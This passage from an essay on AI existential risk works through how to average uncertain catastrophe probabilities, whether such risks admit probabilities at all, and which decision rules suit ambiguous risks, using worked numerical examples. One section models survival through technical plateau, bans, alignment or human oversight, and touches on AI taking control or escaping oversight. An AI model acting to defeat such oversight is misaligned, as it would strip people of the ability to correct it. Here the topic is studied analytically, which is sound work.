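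Uncertainty can raise this average, much as uncertainty about the spread raised the chance of extreme values in Weitzman's argument. Suppose the median estimate is 5 percent and the logarithm of the odds is normally distributed, with about two thirds of the probability between 0.7 and 28 percent. The average is then about 13 percent. But the increase has a limit, because a probability cannot exceed 100 percent. With the same median, any distribution that is symmetrical in the logarithm of the odds has an average below 50 percent, however wide it is.

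*'Dissolving' AI Risk* reaches the opposite conclusion, that allowing for uncertainty lowers the risk. Bates asked respondents about six steps to catastrophe, adapted from Carlsmith's chain. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7 percent, close to the 23.2 percent respondents gave when asked directly for the overall risk. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six answers. About half the results were below 3 percent, and the headline estimate was 1.6 percent.

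The reasoning is that one low answer pulls the whole product down, and a high answer elsewhere cannot make up for it because no step can exceed 100 percent. This is right about what most of the combinations look like. Take just two steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 3 or 33 percent:

| Combination | How likely | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps low | 25% | 0.09% |
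| One low, one high | 50% | 0.99% |
| Both steps high | 25% | 10.89% |

The risk is below 1 percent in three quarters of the draws, but its average is 3.24 percent, which is exactly the product of the two steps' averages (18 percent of 18 percent). The average risk equals this product for any number of steps, as long as the simulation draws each one independently. The simulation therefore shows how the risk is spread out but cannot lower its average.

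The 1.6 percent comes from summarising the results with the geometric mean of the odds instead. For risks of 0.1 and 20 percent, the odds are 1 to 999 and 1 to 4. Multiplying them gives 1 to 3,996, and the square root is about 1 to 63, which is a probability of about 1.6 percent. The arithmetic mean of the same two risks was 10.05 percent. The match between this example and the essay's headline figure is a coincidence.

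Readers of the essay objected that 1.6 percent cannot be the probability of catastrophe if the simulation is right. The risk was above 35 percent in 7.6 percent of the runs, and those runs alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35, or about 2.7, percentage points to the probability. This objection is decisive if the runs represent one person's beliefs about the size of the risk.

Bates borrowed the method from work by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no alien civilisations. If a million civilisations and none are equally likely, the average is half a million, which hides the 50 percent chance that there are none to see. With AI risk, the quantity being averaged is already the probability of the event, so averaging does not hide it in the same way.

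The geometric mean is easier to defend as a way of pooling different people's forecasts. If one forecaster says 0.1 percent and another says 20 percent, we don't have to treat each as having an even chance of being exactly right. Which pooling method is most accurate is partly an empirical question. But if the geometric mean is defended this way, the 1.6 percent depends on the choice of pooling method and does not follow from uncertainty itself.

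Drawing each step's probability independently may also be a mistake, because someone who thinks alignment is hard may also think a misaligned system would be hard to contain. If the probabilities of the two steps in the table were always both low or both high, the average risk would be 5.49 percent instead of 3.24 percent.

### When the spread matters

Bates was right that the spread can matter even to someone who maximises expected utility, when they can learn more before they act. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units, and a safeguard that costs 5 units would eliminate the risk. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 20 percent, and they cannot find out which, the expected loss without the safeguard is 10.05 units, so buying the safeguard is clearly better.

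Now suppose a study could reveal the true risk before they decide. If the risk is 20 percent, they buy the safeguard for 5 units. If it is 0.1 percent, they skip it and accept an expected loss of 0.1 units. The average cost falls from 5 units to 2.55, so the study is worth up to 2.45 units. If they had been certain from the start that the risk was 10.05 percent, the average risk and today's decision would be the same, but the study would be worth nothing.

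Waiting for the study makes sense only if its results come early enough. If half of the danger came before the results, the average loss from waiting would be about 7.3 units, and adopting the safeguard at once would be better. Surviving a decade also reveals little about the risk. If the risk per decade is equally likely to be 0.1 or 20 percent, one safe decade lowers the average risk for the next only from 10.05 to about 9 percent.

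In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, the economist Danial Lashkari points out that people decide whether to adopt AI while they are still learning how dangerous it is. How much they can learn in time is uncertain, since the Forecasting Research Institute's concerned and sceptical forecasters expected that answers to even their best questions would narrow their disagreement only a little.

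### Extinction as an upper limit

If we count only people alive today, the harm from AI cannot exceed about 8 billion deaths. The distribution of harm therefore has a thin tail by Weitzman's definition, even if the probability falls very slowly up to that limit. This limit also means that the conditions for the dismal theorem do not hold.

The extremes matter here, even though thin tails usually suggest they can be ignored, because the distribution has a lump of probability at its worst value. A 1 percent chance of extinction adds 80 million to the expected number of deaths. If AI accidents short of extinction killed an average of 100,000 people over the same period, extinction would account for more than 99.8 percent of the expected deaths.

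Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, makes a similar calculation in money. US government agencies value a typical American life at about $10 million when they assess safety policies. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US output per person (about $85,000). This is a one-time sum, so if the danger is spread over 10 to 20 years, it comes to very roughly 5 to 10 percent of income a year.

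This is the value of removing the whole risk, but spending may remove only part of it. In Jones's main case, a 1 percent risk arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. By comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of output during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

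The best amount depends heavily on the initial risk. The last row of the table applies Jones's formula to the average of 0.1 and 20 percent, and the other rows are his results.

| Risk with no spending | Best spending each year, as a share of output |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | nothing |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |
| 10.05% | about 40% |

Using the geometric mean of 1.6 percent instead of 10.05 percent would make the best amount about 21 percent. The choice of average would therefore change the answer by a factor of about two.

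In this model, the shape of the tail affects the best amount of spending less than the initial risk does. Jones assumes that each extra dollar removes a fixed proportion of the remaining removable risk, which is equivalent to giving the spending needed an exponential tail. If we replace this with a power law with an exponent of 1, and still assume that spending a year's output removes half of the removable risk, the best amount in the main case falls from 15.8 to about 12 percent of output. Changing the initial risk from 0.1 to 10 percent raises the best amount from zero to about 40 percent.

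Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and other inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of output across the simulations and was zero in a third of them. Each simulation gives the best amount for a society that knows the inputs, but a real society has to choose one amount without knowing them. If only the initial risk were uncertain, with every value from 0 to 2 percent equally likely, a society maximising expected utility should act on the average of 1 percent and spend 15.8 percent of output.

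The upper limit on the loss also depends on whether future generations are counted. Jones's main case gives them no weight. When he adds one future population the size of today's, and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of a typical adult today, the loss triples and the optimal spending to reduce the risk rises to 29.5 percent of output. With 500 such populations, the loss would be about 1,000 times the original, and the same formula gives optimal spending of a little over three quarters of output.

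The loss in these cases is finite because they use a fixed number of future people. If that number is uncertain and its distribution has a fat tail, the expected loss could be infinite even if we knew the exact chance of extinction. So fat-tail reasoning can still apply if we put no limit on how much future people count in total, but the tail would describe the number of future people, and evidence about AI would do little to settle its shape.

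Jones values extinction as the death of every individual. Lashkari asks whether the two are the same, since the end of humanity might be a loss beyond all those deaths. He also mentions lasting catastrophes that people survive, such as an extreme concentration of power. If some of these are worse than extinction, extinction is not the upper limit on losses, and we would need another way to decide how bad things can get.

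The benefits of AI may have no limit either. Growiec and Prettner find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and might prefer not to develop the most powerful AI if some of the risk remained. They find that this preference can be overturned only if the utility of consumption has no upper bound, so that enormous wealth can outweigh the chance of extinction. Even then, the planner would pay a lot to make extinction less likely. With unbounded utility, extreme outcomes can therefore dominate the decision in favour of taking the risk as well as against it.

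Weitzman's broader point, that an unlikely worst case can dominate a cost-benefit analysis, applies to AI as long as the loss is large enough and the probability isn't too small. The mathematics of tail shape mostly doesn't carry over. With climate sensitivity, two people can agree on a 5 percent chance of exceeding 5 °C and still disagree greatly about the average harm, because they disagree about the tail beyond it. With AI extinction, once they agree on the probability and the value of what would be lost, there is no tail left to disagree about, but they may have no good way to agree on the probability.

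## Whether AI catastrophe is too uncertain for probabilities

The argument that AI catastrophe is ambiguous has two premises: a probability is rational only if the evidence determines it, and the evidence about AI catastrophe doesn't determine one. If both are true, no single probability is rational, whether 0.1 percent or 50 percent.

The premise about the evidence is fairly easy to defend. Nobody has a frequency or a tested model for AI catastrophe, and informed people still disagree widely after months of discussion. Growiec and Prettner collect estimates from 0 percent (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) to almost 100 percent (the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky), and decline to make a prediction of their own. The other premise is more controversial, because many decision theorists think a rational person needs a probability even when the evidence doesn't support a particular one.

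### Why nobody may be able to know

Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI will cause horrific harm in the next 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent. People who define probability as a frequency have no past cases to count, and he sees no basis for anyone else to choose among these numbers. He thinks an event may have no usable probability because it is new, depends on parts of a system that interact in unknown ways, or is affected by too many factors to list in advance. All three reasons apply to AI catastrophe to some extent.

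He borrows an example from the political theorist Jon Elster. If you press a political scientist, she will give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but Elster doubts anyone would act on it.

The economist Milton Friedman denied that people ever face unknown odds, because we can treat them as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Sunstein replies that an observer could infer probabilities from how his two Labradors behave around cars and strangers, but that doesn't mean the dogs never face unknown odds. This is a good answer to Friedman, because a probability that describes someone's choices may not be one the evidence supports. It doesn't answer Savage, who thought that people *ought* to choose as if they had a single probability for each event.

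Sunstein also claims less than his examples suggest. He contrasts pure uncertainty, where nobody can say anything about the probability, with bounded uncertainty, where it lies in a known range such as 10 to 20 percent. He calls pure uncertainty "pretty rare" and says regulators can often give a range. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, goes further about AI. It argues that risk management presumes a knowledge of outcomes that nobody has, and favors insurance instead. But an insurer would still need some estimate to set a premium.

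In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen used the same ignorance to argue for going ahead with AI. Nobody foresaw what printing or fossil fuels would do, he wrote, and nobody can foresee what AI will do. He called existential risk from AI "a distant possibility, just like every other future". He also argued that long arguments for doom deserve distrust, because destruction is easier to describe than a complicated, coherent future, and so people become more pessimistic the longer they argue.

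Cowen may be right about that bias, but his optimism doesn't follow from it. He notes that fire and printing turned out well on the whole, and Sunstein warns against this kind of reassurance. Keynes wrote that people who can't calculate cope in part by assuming that the present is a better guide to the future than experience shows, and he thought such habits "liable to collapse". Sunstein's example is someone who concludes that AI will be harmless because earlier inventions were. If the future is as unforeseeable as Cowen says, we can't learn much about AI from past inventions.

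### Acting without a number

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Cowen, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution (MR), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is reasoning that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander asks us to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship 100 miles long heading for Earth. Nobody could say what it would do, but that would not be a good reason to relax.

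He considers three ways to rescue the argument:

- New inventions have never wiped out humanity, so the base rate is about zero. But more intelligent successor species have repeatedly replaced their predecessors, which gives a base rate near 100 percent, and someone has to argue for one comparison over the other.
- Extinction is only one of perhaps 100 possible futures, so its chance is 1 percent. But anyone can change that figure by dividing the other futures more finely.
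- Nobody has proved that AI will kill everyone, so we should assume it won't. But early in the Covid pandemic, the lack of studies showing human-to-human transmission did not mean that there was none.

Alexander puts the chance of extinction from AI at 33 percent and complains that Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" could mean almost any number. But Cowen's advice to go ahead with AI implies a limit on that number. Suppose going ahead brings 2 units of benefit and a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm. Expected utility then favors going ahead only if the chance of catastrophe is below 2 percent. Someone who recommends going ahead but refuses to estimate the chance is acting as if it were below 2 percent.

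*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* also had no large statistical trials to rely on. Their probabilities were firmer than those for AI, but the difference was only one of degree. When doing nothing is one of the options, people have to choose using whatever rough estimates they have.

But a choice shows only which side of a threshold someone is on. Going ahead in the example is consistent with a probability of 0.01 percent or 1.9 percent, and also with having no exact probability. Alexander adds that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it 50 percent, but his own objection to counting futures applies here too. Equal shares give extinction 50 percent if the possibilities are "AI kills everyone" and "it doesn't", but 33 percent if they are "AI kills everyone", "AI takes control but spares people" and "neither".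 Sunstein rejects equal shares for the same reason, that they are no better grounded than any other choice.

### Ramsey and Savage

Ramsey and Savage had a stronger argument, because they considered many choices together. Ramsey inferred beliefs from bets, and he counted ordinary actions as bets along with formal wagers. Going to the station, for example, is a bet that the train will run. A government that permits or bans a technology is betting in the same sense, even though nobody could collect on a formal wager about extinction.

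Bets on a smaller disaster can show how betting restricts beliefs. One ticket pays $100 if an AI accident kills at least 1,000 people by 2035, and another pays $100 if none does. Suppose someone values the tickets at $30 and $60, and will buy or sell at those prices. A trader can buy both from her for $90 and be certain to collect $100. If her prices added up to more than $100, the trader could sell her both and again be certain to profit. She avoids a certain loss only if her prices add up to $100, just as the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100 percent.

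Savage derived probabilities from consistency rules for preferences, without using betting prices. One rule is the sure-thing principle. If two safety plans have the same result when nobody builds a dangerous AI, the choice between them should depend only on their results when somebody does. Another rule, completeness, requires a person to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them.

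*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) applies this view to AI. The argument for AI risk might fail if certain claims about the nature of morality are true. The paper argues that rationality requires assigning a probability even to these claims, so they lower the risk but not to zero. It concedes in a footnote that it is unclear how to assign probabilities to such claims, and that standard decision theory may not cover them.

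### Why coherence does not require precision

Ramsey's trader relied on the unstated assumption that each ticket has one price at which the person would both buy and sell. Suppose instead that she will pay at most $5 for the ticket on an accident and won't sell it for less than $30. Her matching prices for the other ticket are $70 and $95. A trader can't sell her both for more than $75 or buy both for less than $125, so the trader can't guarantee that she loses money. Her prices correspond to a probability of 5 to 30 percent.

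At prices between $5 and $30 she has no preference, but she isn't indifferent. If she were indifferent to buying at $15, a $1 discount would make her want the ticket, and it doesn't. She violates completeness, but she can avoid a certain loss without it. So the betting argument shows that beliefs must fit together, not that each must be a single number. The statistician Peter Walley developed a full theory of ranges like hers in the early 1990s.

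Someone with a range may still turn down a certain gain, as the philosopher Adam Elga pointed out in 2010. Suppose a trader offers her the accident ticket for $10 and then the other ticket for $80. Each price falls inside her range, so she may refuse both, even though together they would cost $90 and pay $100. Anyone with a single probability would buy at least one, because the accident ticket is worth buying if the probability of an accident is above 10 percent, and the other is worth buying if it is below 20 percent. If she knows that both offers are coming, she can avoid the mistake by considering them together.

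Dilation is a stranger problem, in which a person's range of probabilities gets wider whatever the new evidence is. Suppose that exactly 100 of 1,000 AI systems are dangerous, and each one passes or fails a safety test. The test is equally accurate for dangerous and safe systems, but nobody knows how accurate it is. It could be right 90 percent of the time or only 40 percent, which is worse than guessing.

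| | Test right 90% of the time | Test right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that fail | 180, of which 90 are dangerous | 580, of which 40 are dangerous |
| Chance that a failed system is dangerous | 50% | 7% |
| Systems that pass | 820, of which 10 are dangerous | 420, of which 60 are dangerous |
| Chance that a passed system is dangerous | 1% | 14% |

Before the test, someone with a set of priors puts the chance that a given system is dangerous at exactly 10 percent. To learn from the result, she applies Bayes's rule to each prior. If the system fails, her probabilities range from 7 to 50 percent, and if it passes, they range from 1 to 14 percent. She knows beforehand that either result will turn a precise probability into a range, so if she dislikes ambiguity enough, she might pay to avoid seeing the result.

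Someone with a single prior avoids this. If she takes the test to be right 65 percent of the time on average, her probability of danger becomes 17 percent after a fail and 6 percent after a pass. Defenders of ranges can reply that the 65 percent is invented, and that a wide range correctly shows how little she can learn from the result until someone checks the test. That seems right about what she should believe, but it also means that more testing can leave a regulator with a wider range than before, at least until there is evidence about how reliable the tests are.

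### Survival stories nobody has thought of

All of this assumes that people know what the possibilities are. Unawareness of how AI might destroy humanity, or how humanity might survive, is a separate problem. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), describe four ways to survive over the next few thousand years:

- technical plateau, in which scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful;
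- cultural plateau, in which humanity bans the research that would make it so;
- alignment, in which powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity;
- oversight, in which people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of doing so.

Cappelen and colleagues define destruction as extinction, near-extinction or a loss of human autonomy. Destruction happens only if all four layers of protection fail, so its probability is the product of each layer's chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed. The risk is 0.01 percent if every layer has a 90 percent chance of working, 6.25 percent if each has a 50 percent chance, and 66 percent if each has a 10 percent chance. Cappelen and colleagues think each layer faces serious obstacles, so they reject the most optimistic case and put the risk at 5 percent or more.

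Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that this model leaves out two kinds of uncertainty. One is state-space uncertainty, which means not knowing whether the list of possibilities is complete. A fifth layer could represent all the other ways to survive, but nobody knows how likely it is to work. If the original four layers each have a 50 percent chance of working, adding a fifth with the same chance cuts the risk from 6.25 to about 3.1 percent. If the fifth layer instead contains four separate ways to survive, each with a 50 percent chance, the risk falls to 0.39 percent. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for either a number or a range.

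That conclusion is too strong for his example. More ways to survive can only lower the risk, so if the 50 percent figures for the original layers are right, the risk can't exceed 6.25 percent. But Grossi gives a reason to doubt those figures. Some methods of oversight would use aligned AI to watch other AI, and these fail if alignment fails. If half of oversight's chance of success comes from such methods, that chance falls from 50 to 25 percent once alignment has failed, and the risk rises to about 9.4 percent.

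Option uncertainty means not knowing what an option would lead to. Suppose governments try to ban advanced AI and research funding dries up, but a powerful system appears anyway, mostly because AI improved itself. Researchers would then know less about how to control it than if nobody had tried the ban. The model includes the chance that a ban fails, but not how a failed attempt would affect oversight.

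An analyst who thinks of this effect can add it. Suppose a technical plateau, alignment and oversight each have a 50 percent chance of preventing catastrophe if nobody attempts a ban, for a risk of 12.5 percent. A failed attempt reduces oversight's chance to 30 percent. An attempt with a 50 percent chance of success then lowers the risk to 8.75 percent, but one with a 20 percent chance raises it to 14 percent. Attempting a ban reduces the risk only if the chance of success is above about 29 percent. This sort of calculation can't include effects that nobody has imagined.

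### Whether "catastrophe or not" covers everything

A Bayesian can reply that being unaware of some mechanisms doesn't matter, because every mechanism, known or unknown, either leads to an AI catastrophe or doesn't. In the urn example, by contrast, the player had left out a possible outcome, the green ball. The reply is logically correct as long as "catastrophe" is clearly defined.

Leonard Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, accepts the logic but thinks it misses the problem. Someone can always add one category for all the stories not yet considered, but can't estimate its probability without any idea of what it contains. His example is a future with many powerful AI systems, none of which can take over because the others would stop it. One could classify this as oversight, but that would not help if the person who estimated oversight's chance of success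 had never thought of such a future.

Dung suggests using the two kinds of argument to bound the risk. Survival stories overestimate the risk when they leave out ways to survive, so they give an upper bound. Arguments for catastrophe, such as Carlsmith's chain, leave out other routes to disaster, so they give a lower bound. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong. This is a useful check, but both bounds still depend on subjective probabilities for the stories that people have considered.

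The upper bound also assumes that each survival story ends in survival. Kate Vredenburgh questions this in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, using a comparison with a financial crisis. AI that is not especially powerful could spread through the economy, the military and politics, and gradually leave them too fragile to withstand a shock. A technical plateau might not prevent that. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that their definition of a plateau excludes AI that could cause extinction over hundreds of years. This keeps the categories distinct, but someone who estimated the chance of a plateau without considering slow decline would have to redo the estimate.

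They grant Dung that their method gives only an upper bound, but doubt that the bound is far too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. The usual reasons for staying away are illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter, and it would be odd if the friend stayed away for some other reason. The comparison doesn't seem to help them much, because people know the usual reasons from seeing many guests fail to turn up, and nobody has seen whether a civilisation survives powerful AI.

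It can also be unclear which outcomes count as catastrophe. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo imagines someone a century ago asking whether humans will be extinct in 1,000 years. If people by then have merged with AI or exist only as software, neither yes nor no is a good answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's numerical definition of extinction removes most of this doubt, but probabilities based on it may leave out some of the futures people fear.

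### How much the evidence can support

People who say AI catastrophe is too uncertain for probabilities may mean that no number applies, that the evidence supports only a wide interval, or that a single number is possible but fragile.

The claim that no number applies is the hardest to defend. AI is at least as likely to kill a tenth of humanity as to cause extinction, because extinction includes the lesser disaster, and a catastrophe is at least as likely by 2100 as by 2030. Such comparisons restrict the probabilities. Someone who kept every probability from 0 to 100 percent open also couldn't learn from evidence. If an event is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, observing it moves a range of 1 to 50 percent up to about 9 to 91 percent but leaves a range of 0 to 100 percent unchanged.

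A probability is fragile if a little more evidence would change it a lot. If a coin has landed heads in 5,000 of 10,000 tosses, the estimated chance of heads is 50 percent, and ten more heads in a row barely change it. For a coin whose bias could equally well be anything, the first estimate is also 50 percent, but ten heads in a row raise it to 92 percent. Many people who give a figure for AI catastrophe probably mean something like the second 50 percent. This is a reasonable way to report a belief, but it doesn't show that the evidence supports that figure over nearby ones.

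The evidence best supports a wide interval. Its ends are also judgments, but some values can be ruled out more firmly than others. If we have equal confidence in each of the four layers in the survival-story model, a risk above 90 percent requires each layer to have at least a 97 percent chance of failing. That is hard to justify for all four, especially if there may be other ways to survive. A risk below 0.1 percent requires each layer to have about an 82 percent chance of working, which is optimistic but much less extreme. An interval from a fraction of 1 percent to several tens of percent therefore seems defensible for the long period the model covers.

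Informed people could give quite different probabilities within that interval without making an identifiable mistake. Someone who prefers to act on a single number can choose one, but should present it as a personal judgment. For a specific event in the near future, such as AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2030, the interval would be narrower and much lower.

### Belief and public justification

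Part of this dispute is about what people should say in public. Ngo describes two conventions. Under what he calls inside-view norms, people report what their own model of the world implies. Under Knightian norms, they first adjust for possible errors in the model that they can't identify.

In his example, one person says the chance of existential catastrophe from AI is 90 percent. The other replies that nobody can predict the future that well, and both get frustrated before discussing AI. If the first had said they could see very few plausible ways to survive, the other could have asked why. People who hold that view could report a probability of 10, 50 or 90 percent, depending on how much they distrust their models.

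Suppose two people share a model that puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 90 percent, and both think there is a 60 percent chance that the model is missing something important. Ngo suggests that the clearest report would keep this doubt separate, which here would mean 36 percent catastrophe, 4 percent no catastrophe and 60 percent unknown. In practice, he says, people often add the unknown part to whichever side they think doesn't have the burden of proof. The reported risk is then 36 percent if the burden is on those who predict catastrophe, and 96 percent if it is on those who predict safety. The two people could therefore report risks 60 percentage points apart, even though they agree on the model and on how likely it is to be missing something.

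Assuming there is no risk if the model is wrong is hard to defend as a statement of belief, because some chance of catastrophe would remain. If that chance is 5 percent, the overall risk is 39 percent, and if it is 50 percent, the overall risk is 66 percent. Some of Ngo's readers similarly argued that doubting a pessimistic model is reassuring only if there are independent reasons to expect a good outcome.

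If two people disagree about the probability of AI catastrophe but would pay the same amount for a safeguard, they differ over which number they can defend to others, not over what they believe. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is partly of this kind. They accept that a unique event can have a probability, but think a government needs one it can justify to sceptics. An official could privately believe the risk is 10 percent and still think it wrong to restrict other people on that basis alone.

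Cowen and Alexander disagree about whether to go ahead with AI, as well as how to report the risk. One of Ngo's readers took Cowen to mean that societies have done well by letting people act on their own judgment when nobody can foresee the results, and should keep doing so. Alexander thinks the chance of extinction is about one in three, and would not go ahead as Cowen would even if both of them stopped using numbers.

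## Decision rules for ambiguous risks

Suppose an AI catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units and its probability could be 0.1, 1 or 10 percent. The evidence does not favour any of the three, so they make up the set of priors. A government can require a safeguard that costs 3 units and halves the probability.

| Probability of catastrophe | Expected loss without the safeguard | Expected loss with it |
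|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 3.05 |
| 1% | 1 | 3.5 |
| 10% | 10 | 8 |

The safeguard is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above 6 percent, because halving a 6 percent probability reduces the expected loss by 3 units, the amount spent on the safeguard. It is therefore worthwhile under only one of the three priors.

To apply expected utility, the government has to weight the priors. The losses are in units of utility, so the best option is the one with the lowest expected loss. With equal weights, the expected loss is 3.7 without the safeguard and 4.85 with it, so the government should reject the safeguard. If the 0.1 and 1 percent priors get equal weights, the government should adopt it only when the 10 percent prior has more than about 58 percent of the total weight.

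Sometimes there are good grounds for the weights. *Should climate policy account for ambiguity?* (Heal and Millner, 2015) gives the example of Nate Silver, who weighted election polls partly by their past accuracy and got a better forecast than any single poll. Heal and Millner don't think anyone can do this for the long-run effects of climate policy, because the world has warmed too little so far to test the models. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have no track record at all. Expected utility treats a made-up weight exactly like a well-tested one, which is Heal and Millner's main reason for looking at other rules.

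### Requiring the priors to agree

In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley proposed a unanimity rule, under which one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected utility under every prior. The safeguard has higher expected utility under some priors and lower under others, so the rule doesn't rank the two options. Bewley added that people should then keep the status quo, which means a government would keep the safeguard if it already had it but would not introduce it otherwise.

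Anyone who accepts the set of priors has to accept a recommendation on which they all agree, but there may be very few such recommendations. Heal and Millner object that the rule could not rank two policies even if 999 out of 1,000 plausible distributions favoured the same one. In the example, a government without the safeguard would introduce it only if it cost less than 0.05 units, the amount it saves when the probability is 0.1 percent.

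It may also be unclear what the status quo is. A company that has always released its new systems may see the next release as the status quo, while a regulator may see it as a world without that system. They could apply the same rule to the same priors and reach opposite conclusions.

### Judging each option by its worst prior

Maxmin expected utility always gives an answer. It ranks each option by its expected utility under the prior least favourable to that option, and the highest-ranked option is chosen. For both options that prior is 10 percent, which makes the expected loss 10 without the safeguard and 8 with it, so the government should require the safeguard.

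In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person follows this rule if and only if her choices obey a short list of conditions. Two of these differ from the standard theory:

- Uncertainty aversion is a liking for hedges. Someone who values bets on red and black from Ellsberg's unknown urn equally must like a coin toss between them at least as much, because the toss removes the ambiguity.
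- Certainty independence says that combining two options with the same sure thing must not change which is better. The standard theory requires this for any third option, but an uncertain one might hedge the first option and not the second.

Gilboa and Schmeidler, like Savage, infer beliefs from choices. Their theorem shows that a person whose choices satisfy their axioms acts as if she had some set of priors, but a government can't use it to determine which priors the evidence supports.

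One criticism of the theorem is that its definition of rational choice already includes pessimism. Heal and Millner reply that economists who use Savage's theory also assume a dislike of risk, and just do so later, when they choose a utility function. This seems fair, but it shows only that a government may be this cautious, not that it must be.

The statistician Abraham Wald had earlier advocated a simpler rule, maximin, which compares options by their worst outcomes and ignores probabilities. In the example, the worst outcome is a loss of 100 without the safeguard and 103 with it, since the catastrophe could still happen. Maximin therefore rejects the safeguard, although maxmin expected utility recommends it. If a different safeguard ruled out the catastrophe, maximin would justify giving up almost 100 units for it, even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion.

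*Objective and Subjective Rationality* defines a choice as objectively rational if it is at least as good as the alternative under every prior (unanimity), and as subjectively rational if it has the better worst case (the worst-prior rule). Roughly, the chooser could convince anyone else that an objectively rational choice is right, while nobody could convince her that a subjectively rational choice is wrong. By these definitions, requiring the safeguard is subjectively but not objectively rational, so an official could defend the choice but couldn't claim that the evidence compelled it.

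A government that finds the worst-prior rule too pessimistic can also give some weight to the best prior. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) uses this weighted rule for a central planner because it needs only a set of priors, not weights on all of them. If the worst prior has a weight of 0.5, going without the safeguard is better, with a score of 5.05 against 5.525, where lower is better. If the weight is 0.7, the safeguard is better, with 6.515 against 7.03. The break-even weight is about 0.6. The rule does not use the intermediate 1 percent prior, and the weight reflects the government's attitude to ambiguity rather than its knowledge of AI.

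### Regret and robust policies

Savage thought his own theory had limits, and suggested minimax regret for cases with very little information. Regret is how much worse an option does than the best option under the same prior. If the probability of catastrophe is 0.1 percent, a government loses 2.95 units more with the safeguard than without it. If the probability is 10 percent, it loses 2 units more without the safeguard than with it. Minimax regret selects the option with the smallest maximum regret, so the government should reject the safeguard.

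This differs from the worst-prior rule because it counts only the part of a loss that the choice could change. A loss of 10 looks much worse than a loss of 3.05, but the safeguard would have prevented only 2 of the 10 units.

Under the regret rule, adding an option that nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose the government could also remove the risk entirely by banning the technology, at a cost of 6 units.

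| Option | Regret at 0.1% | Regret at 1% | Regret at 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Safeguard | 2.95 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.95 |
| Ban | 5.9 | 5 | 0 | 5.9 |

The government should now choose the safeguard, which it rejected before the ban was an option. Adding the ban provides no new information about the probability of catastrophe or how well the safeguard works. Someone could defend the change by arguing that a missed opportunity is a real reason for regret, but it lets whoever draws up the list of options influence the result.

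Robust decision making, which the policy researcher Robert Lempert helped develop, is a method for finding policies that do tolerably well across many scenarios rather than best in one. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of economic models of climate change, covers minimax regret and the worst-case rule. One study it describes, Iverson (2012), applied minimax regret to climate policy with uncertain inputs including climate sensitivity, the damage from warming, and how much weight to put on the environment relative to growth.

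Analysts who work this way can also use the weaknesses of one policy to design another. Suppose a lighter safeguard costs 1 unit and cuts the probability of catastrophe by a quarter. Its expected losses under the three priors are 1.075, 1.75 and 8.5. Under each prior, it is at most 1 unit worse than the better of the other two options, doing nothing and the full safeguard. With equal weights on the priors, its average loss is 3.775, slightly more than the 3.7 from doing nothing. The government could start with the lighter safeguard and move to the full one if new evidence favoured the 10 percent prior.

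"Tolerably well" still needs a definition. Only the full safeguard qualifies if it means an expected loss of no more than 8.25 under any prior, and only the lighter one if it means coming within 1 unit of the best option. Choosing a definition requires a judgment about acceptable losses, which a government may find easier to make and defend than a judgment about probability.

### Disliking the spread between priors

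The rules described so far either ignore how plausible each prior is or use only the extremes. In 2005, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed smooth ambiguity aversion, which uses all the priors without treating the result as an ordinary probability.

The calculation starts with an option's expected loss under each prior. It then applies a function that makes large expected losses count more than in proportion to their size, and averages the results using a second-order distribution. With an exponential function, an option has the score

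(1/*a*) × ln(average of e^(*aL*))

where *L* is the expected loss under a prior and *a* is the degree of ambiguity aversion. The lower score is better. The table uses equal weights.

| Ambiguity aversion, *a* | Score without the safeguard | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 3.70 | 4.85 |
| 0.1 | 4.77 | 5.11 |
| 0.2 | 5.83 | 5.38 |
| 1 | 8.90 | 6.92 |

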